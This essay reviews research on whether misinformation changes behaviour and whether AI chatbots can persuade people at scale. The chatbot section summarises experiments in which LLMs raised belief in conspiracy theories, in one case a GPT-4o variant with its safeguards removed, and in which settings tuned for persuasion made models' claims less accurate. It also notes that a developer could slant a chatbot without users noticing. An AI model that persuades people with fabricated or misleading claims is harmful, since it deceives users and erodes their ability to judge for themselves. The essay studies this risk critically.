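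Three of the same researchers had explained the logic more fully two years earlier in a comment, *Thinking Clearly About Misinformation*. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues ask what would happen if all misinformation disappeared. If it were merely a symptom, nothing else would change, which they find clearly implausible. Mercier could answer that people would make up new excuses and behave as before, so the thought experiment doesn't settle much by itself. Their comparison with a fire is more helpful, since a fire needs both oxygen and a lit match, but we blame the match because oxygen is always there. By the same reasoning, a false claim is the better explanation when the claim is new and the distrust is old. When the same conspiracy theories are available everywhere but catch on mainly in corrupt countries, distrust explains more.

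Tay and colleagues also cite the best evidence against Mercier's premise, a study of American cable television. A channel's position in the line-up varies more or less at random between localities and affects how much people watch it, so researchers can compare places where people watched more of a channel because of its position. With this method, the study found that exposure to unreliable news sources reduced social distancing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Viewers' existing attitudes can't easily explain this, because the extra viewing came from the channel's position. But the design doesn't separate the effect of false statements from that of everything else the channels broadcast, and few people can have had settled habits about a disease that had just appeared.

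*The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025) also reports experimental evidence that climate misinformation made people less likely to sign petitions to stop global warming. Signing a petition is real behaviour, but it takes almost no effort, and Mercier's theory already allows that people are less careful about things that don't affect them personally.

The link from belief to behaviour looks weak. Adams et al. (2023), in *(Why) is misinformation a problem*, reviewed work from many disciplines and called the evidence that misinformation causes harmful behaviour weak. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (2025) puts the average correlation between a belief and the matching behaviour at 0.17, so belief accounts for about 3% of the variation in what people do. The relationship is small, but the 3% figure understates it. If half of a population held some belief and half acted in the matching way,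 a correlation of 0.17 would mean that 58.5% of believers acted that way, compared with 41.5% of everyone else. Some of the correlation may come from distrust or another common cause.

Van der Linden's side reports a similar drop. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association that he helped write, describes misinformation's effects on beliefs as typically very large and its effects on attitudes as modest.

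Surveys of vaccine refusal don't show which side is right. Zilinsky and Theocharis (2025), in *Conspiracism and government distrust predict COVID-19 vaccine refusal*, used data on 19,037 people in several countries. Their result fits Altay and Mercier's account, but a tendency to believe in conspiracies could itself come partly from misinformation. Roozenbeek, van den Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in institutions and misinformation susceptibility both independently explain vaccine skepticism*, found that each factor explained some skepticism that the other didn't. This counts against the view that distrust alone explains vaccine skepticism, although being susceptible to misinformation is not the same as having been exposed to it.

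### The MMR vaccine

Mercier and van der Linden disagreed most sharply over the case of Andrew Wakefield, a British doctor whose 1998 paper in *The Lancet* linked the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism. The claim was false, and the journal later retracted the paper.

Mercier thinks we should ask why most parents accept vaccines, not why some refuse them, because taking something from a sick person, processing it and injecting it into a healthy baby is such a strange idea that rejection is the natural response. As evidence that Wakefield's claim did little, he pointed to the United States. Refusal of MMR rose slightly there in the first couple of years, when doctors took the paper seriously but the media hardly mentioned it. Massive coverage came later, and he said vaccination rates then didn't drop at all. This is the best causal evidence he offered in the debate, because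 the public's exposure to the claim rose sharply and its behaviour didn't change.

Van der Linden replied that vaccination had fallen massively in the United Kingdom. Mercier offered to show him a graph showing otherwise. Undark's fact-check found that MMR vaccination did fall in the UK after the paper, and that claims of vaccine injury rose in the US.

The British case is a problem for Mercier. If parents' dislike of vaccination is as old as vaccination, it can't explain by itself why they began to avoid one vaccine after 1998. The false claim is the obvious candidate, unless trust in doctors or government collapsed at the same time. His American example also supports him less than it seems to. Undark reports speculation in the underlying study that some doctors became hesitant to prescribe the vaccine. If they did, a false paper affected children whose parents may never have heard of Wakefield,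 by changing what doctors recommended. Tay and colleagues have this kind of indirect effect in mind. It also fits Mercier's theory of trust, since a leading medical journal is the sort of source that vigilant people believe.

Altay and Mercier's concession about the form of false beliefs also matters more than they allow. A parent who is vaguely uneasy about vaccines can learn from a story about MMR which injection to refuse. The form of the rioters' beliefs mattered in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 too, because anger alone wouldn't have brought them all to the same building on the same day. Mercier said that the rioters already had strong beliefs about Trump and sought out media that confirmed them, and that earlier claims of a rigged election played a role only "at the margin". Rothschild was not convinced, and suggested that very specific false claims had helped to organise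 people who were already angry.

### How much misinformation there is

In the debate, both men accepted that fake news in the narrow sense makes up 1% to 5% of the news people consume, but they disagreed about whether to count only that. Van der Linden also counts misleading content, such as true facts taken out of context. By that definition, he said, misleading health information makes up perhaps 20% to 30% of what people see in their feeds. He also cited estimates that manipulated political images can make up as much as a quarter of all images people see on a platform like Facebook.

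This greatly lowers the break-even ratio. Van der Linden didn't do the calculation himself, but his figures fit the same formula. At a share of 20% the ratio is 80/20, or 4, and at 30% it is 70/30, or about 2.3. The appeal of misinformation would then have to grow only two to four times as much as that of reliable content to cancel out the gain, instead of 20 to 100 times.

The new figures can't directly replace the old ones, however, because they are shares of different things. The lower estimate is a share of the news people consume, whereas a feed also contains jokes, family photographs and posts that people scroll past. Van der Linden's figure is specific to health, and it isn't clear whether he meant a share of the whole feed or of the health posts in it. If one post in twenty is about health and 20% to 30% of those are misleading, misleading health posts make up 1% to 1.5% of the feed.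 The sceptics' numbers also depend on the denominator. Altay and colleagues cite an estimate that fake news is 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet, but much of that diet isn't news.

Van der Linden suspects that people see more misinformation than anyone has measured, partly because nobody adds up what they see across platforms, on television and in conversation. He also asks why companies would withhold their data if it showed that users mostly see good information. This argument is weak because companies have other reasons to withhold it, including their users' privacy.

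He has a better case for the wider definition itself. In Mercier's theory, people check whether a claim is plausible and whether its source is trustworthy, and a selective but accurate story in a respectable newspaper passes both checks. Tay and colleagues point out that counts based on a list of fake news sites leave such stories out. A false narrative can also spread through mainstream coverage to people who never saw the original. But calling something misleading takes more judgement than calling it false, and a wider definition will include more ordinary political argument.

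Mercier may be closer to his critics here than the debate suggests. In *Lutter contre la désinformation*, a report Mercier co-edited for his institute, Darcy (2025) describes disinformation as infrequent and limited in its effect on behaviour. Darcy nevertheless sees a serious threat in the general decay of the information environment, including the exploitation of ambiguity and the decline of the media, some of which van der Linden would call misinformation.

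### Asking when and how

Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, think that researchers should ask when and how misinformation shapes public opinion rather than whether it does. They attribute many of the field's contradictory findings to differing definitions of misinformation. Researchers who count false stories from clickbait sites find that the average person sees very few, while those who include highly partisan material from mainstream outlets find much larger effects. Pasquetto and her colleagues want researchers to state in every study what they counted as misinformation, why, and how far their findings apply elsewhere.

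They also want researchers to start with particular communities. People from non-Western countries who live in the West, for example, may be targets of influence operations by both their old and new governments. The false claims they see are often mixed with true ones in a larger story, so testing isolated headlines would miss much of what misleads them.

False or unreliable information seems to have changed what people did when a disease was new, and when a respected journal warned parents about a particular vaccine. Late campaign messages had almost no effect on American voters, who already knew which party they preferred. Mercier's premise fits those voters much better than it fits the parents.

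But local answers don't settle how high a priority fighting misinformation should be, which Mercier told Undark was the question at stake. He thinks it should be nowhere near the top of the list when governments decide where to put extra effort, though he doesn't consider it useless. Van der Linden thinks it belongs higher because misinformation makes other problems worse, including wars and climate change. Deciding between them would require adding up many local effects, including indirect ones that hardly anyone has measured. At the end of the debate, Mercier said that in principle it would be interesting to run a study together, and van der Linden suggested starting with something they agreed on.

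## Whether chatbots can persuade people at scale

Mercier helped to test a persuasive chatbot several months before ChatGPT came out. *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (Altay, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) starts from the premise that discussion convinces people better than one-way messages do, but that nobody can hold a discussion with millions of people. The chatbot imitated a discussion about genetically modified (GM) food by letting participants pick the arguments that seemed relevant to them and showing them only replies that the researchers had prepared.

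Other participants saw a control message, a short argument that scientists agree GM food is safe, or the full list of objections and replies at once. The short argument improved attitudes to GM food, and the replies to objections improved them much more. People who had disliked GM food the most changed their minds the most, though they also had the most room to change. But Altay and colleagues found no evidence that the chatbot persuaded people better than the plain list. The experiment therefore supports Mercier's view that good arguments work, but not the idea that a back-and-forth makes them more persuasive. However, a menu is a poor substitute for a discussion because people can't raise objections that the designers didn't foresee. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, can respond to whatever a person types.

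### Mercier's case against worrying

When Wiblin asked him about LLMs in the 80,000 Hours interview, Mercier said he didn't think we should worry. He added that he knew about misinformation but not much about LLMs, so he might be underestimating something.

His main argument, as in the 2023 paper, was that the difficulty of getting people's attention limits mass persuasion. He said you can hire someone to write an opinion piece for a few thousand dollars, but getting more than a few hundred people to read it on Facebook is expensive, and perhaps one in a hundred of those who click will finish it.

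Wiblin then asked about an AI that argues better than any human. He suggested that, on Mercier's view, there is a limit to persuasiveness not far above the most persuasive people alive today. Mercier agreed, but his reason was again about attention. He said that if an AI wrote the most persuasive book ever, five people would read it, and they would probably already have strong views. The claim that few people would listen is separate from the claim that there is a limit to how far a message can move those who do. Experiments can test the second claim fairly easily, and Mercier said little in its defence.

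Mercier was more open to the idea that personalised arguments could persuade people. He assumed the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more of his readers if he could talk to each of them and answer their objections, so any gain from AI would probably come from personalisation. He also mentioned an experiment in which canvassers talked to people at home about trans rights for 20 minutes, with a small but discernible effect. He thought many such conversations could change a society, but found it hard to imagine how anyone could scale them up. An LLM can hold as many conversations at once as there are people willing to have them, but Mercier replied that people don't have that much time. He also pointed out that an argument tailored to one person is harder to pass on to friends, and much persuasion happens second-hand.

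Finally, he argued that whether people believe a claim depends on who vouches for it. People believe a photograph in *The New York Times* because the newspaper's reputation would suffer if the photograph were fake, and better fakes don't change that.

### Facts, true and false

Early evidence on LLMs seemed to support Mercier. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model tried to talk them out of it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Evidence that addressed people's own reasons weakened belief even in a group with a reputation for being unreachable.

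A much larger study examined what makes an LLM persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points.

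This time, conversation did help. A 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model shifted them by about 9. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. That fits what Mercier said about Singer. Giving the model data about the person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, added only 0.43 points on average, so answering people's objections seems to matter much more than having this data.

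The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values and the sympathetic listening that canvassers use did worse than that basic instruction. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more, by roughly 0.3 points per extra claim. These results fit a theory in which people change their minds when given reasons.

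The reasons the models gave didn't have to be true to persuade people. Fact-checking rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.1 if they initially disagreed, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, so the false claims may be only a by-product of making so many claims. Still, the inaccuracy didn't make the models less persuasive.

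Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested more directly whether chatbots can persuade people of falsehoods. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of the model with almost all its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.7 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. One participant began 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aeroplanes to control people's behaviour. The model cited supposedly classified documents and laboratory findings of metals in the air, and the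 participant ended up 99% sure.

Participants rated the AI that argued for conspiracies as more informative than the one that argued against them, and its arguments as stronger. However, very large changes of mind were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it.

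Two other results are more encouraging. The researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI had misled them, and had them talk to a second AI that corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to below where it had started. So the new beliefs were shallow, as Mercier might have expected, but the researchers admitted the deception and corrected it at once, which propagandists don't do. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.8 points, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the conspiracy, while its ability to lower belief hardly changed (11.2 points). But it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive true statements and leaving out context.

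These results show a gap in Mercier's account of how people evaluate arguments. Anyone could check the reasoning in the Linda puzzle, but nobody can check a laboratory finding during a chat, so a vigilant listener should look at the source instead. The participants had little reason to trust the LLM, except that researchers had provided it. It helps Mercier's case that they had chosen theories they already found half plausible. The experiments don't show that an LLM can convince someone of a conspiracy theory they find absurd.

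Telling people that they are talking to a machine doesn't seem to make them more careful either. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that argued for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants. It introduced itself as a human to some people and as an AI to others, and persuaded both groups equally. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an LLM wrote all the replies, but people who thought they were talking to an AI were persuaded more than those who thought they were talking to a human. They saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind, so they argued back less. One of the topics was whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may defend their views on immigration harder. But if Tomaino is right, people give up one of their defences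 against persuasion when they talk to an AI, which can keep arguing indefinitely.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) directly tested Mercier's proposed ceiling on persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people in the UK. Most of the conversations were about political issues, and the researchers measured the change in agreement on a 100-point scale. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

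The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. Another group was the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
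|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was reliably above the AI's average.

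AI was therefore about one and a half times as persuasive as the elite debaters. Whether that is "not that far above" the best humans is partly a matter of judgment, but the reason for the AI's lead supports Mercier more than the size of the lead does. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It seems to have won by making more claims (about 37 per conversation, against 12 when slowed down) rather than by wording them more persuasively. The set-up also put the humans at a disadvantage because they couldn't paste in prepared text. Mercier may be right that one good argument can only do so much, but he didn't consider what happens when one side can make three times as many arguments.

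Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Of the study's results, this is probably the hardest to reconcile with a theory of vigilance.

In the final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when it costs them no more than a pound. The fundraisers normally talk to people out loud and might do better that way.

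These effects mostly wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

Persuading people about candidates also looks harder than persuading them about policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment on the 2024 American election in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. That is much more than we would expect from a canvasser late in a campaign, based on Kalla and Broockman's field experiments. But a shift of a few points on a scale may not change anyone's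 vote, and the canvassers had to find people who would open the door.

### What a listener costs

Researchers paid people to take part in nearly all these experiments. In the contest with the debaters, participants earned about £12 an hour and a typical conversation took 14 minutes, so each conversation cost roughly £2.80. Neither side had to compete for people's attention, the resource Mercier considers scarce. In the *Science* experiments, people could leave after two exchanges without losing any money, but they stayed for seven on average. That suggests they didn't mind the conversation, though people who sign up for surveys may enjoy such conversations more than most.

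To estimate how much it costs to get people's attention, Chen and colleagues first ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people. Chatbots persuaded about as well as a three-minute video of a teacher in one experiment, and about as well as real campaign advertisements in the other. On one immigration question, support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher after a month.

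Next they worked out what it would cost to produce such changes outside a survey. The calculation is simple:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ chance of persuading them.

For chatbots, they assumed the survey's 5% chance of persuading a voter and tried three ways of finding people to talk to. Ads through Meta, Facebook's parent company, produced conversations at $3.68 each, or $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people a dollar to chat lowered this to $53, and using a paid survey panel lowered it to $48. For ordinary video ads, they assumed a price of 5 cents per view and a 0.05% chance of persuasion, or $100 per persuaded voter.

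Chatbots' apparent cost advantage over advertising depends almost entirely on one assumption. The 0.05% comes from assuming that an advertisement works only 1% as well in real life as in a survey, while a chatbot works equally well in both. Of the 12 experts the researchers consulted, the most pessimistic gave the 1% figure. The median answer was 14%, at which advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. The researchers had reason to be cautious, since campaign advertising usually does very little. But they also admit that people on the survey panel engaged more with the chatbot than people who came from Meta, so the chatbot's 5% is probably too high. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that AI has made persuasion cheaper.

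The recruitment figures are firmer, and they support Mercier. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the same advertisement to half of all American adults would yield about 57,000 persuaded voters. That may be optimistic, because people respond better to a university than to a campaign. Recruiting through the survey panel would yield about 5,500 persuaded voters before the panel had no more Americans to recruit.

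### People who come to the chatbot

The calculation assumes that a persuader has to find an audience, but people now open chatbots on their own initiative, so nobody has to buy their attention. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025. By 2026, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots every week, sometimes to talk about politics.

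This loosens the bottleneck much more for the companies that run chatbots than for anyone else. A campaign or a foreign government can't make ChatGPT argue its case to ChatGPT's users. It still has to get people to reply to a text message or a post, and some campaigns and covert operations now reportedly use AI to do this. A developer could decide which positions its model will argue for, and users would already be talking to it. Mercier's best answer would be that slanting a chatbot would put the company's reputation at risk, since rivals and journalists would have every reason to expose it. That is a real safeguard, but it relies on outsiders testing the model, because the experiments suggest that users wouldn't notice the slant.

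The fading of effects is also less reassuring when people use chatbots every day. A single conversation has little effect after ten months, but someone who asks a chatbot about the news every morning has hundreds of conversations in that time. We don't know whether their effects add up. People may learn to discount a chatbot that keeps pushing the same opinion, or they may come to trust it as they would a friend. Mercier and his co-authors mentioned a possibility close to the second in a 2023 footnote. But most people don't use chatbots to have their politics challenged, and an assistant that kept steering the conversation to immigration would soon lose users.

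Mercier does not appear to have commented publicly on the results from 2025 and 2026, but his co-author Felix Simon has. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that models have become very good at changing people's minds in conversation, but argues that it may be harder to turn this into real influence. He therefore concedes most of the argument about ability while keeping the one about attention.
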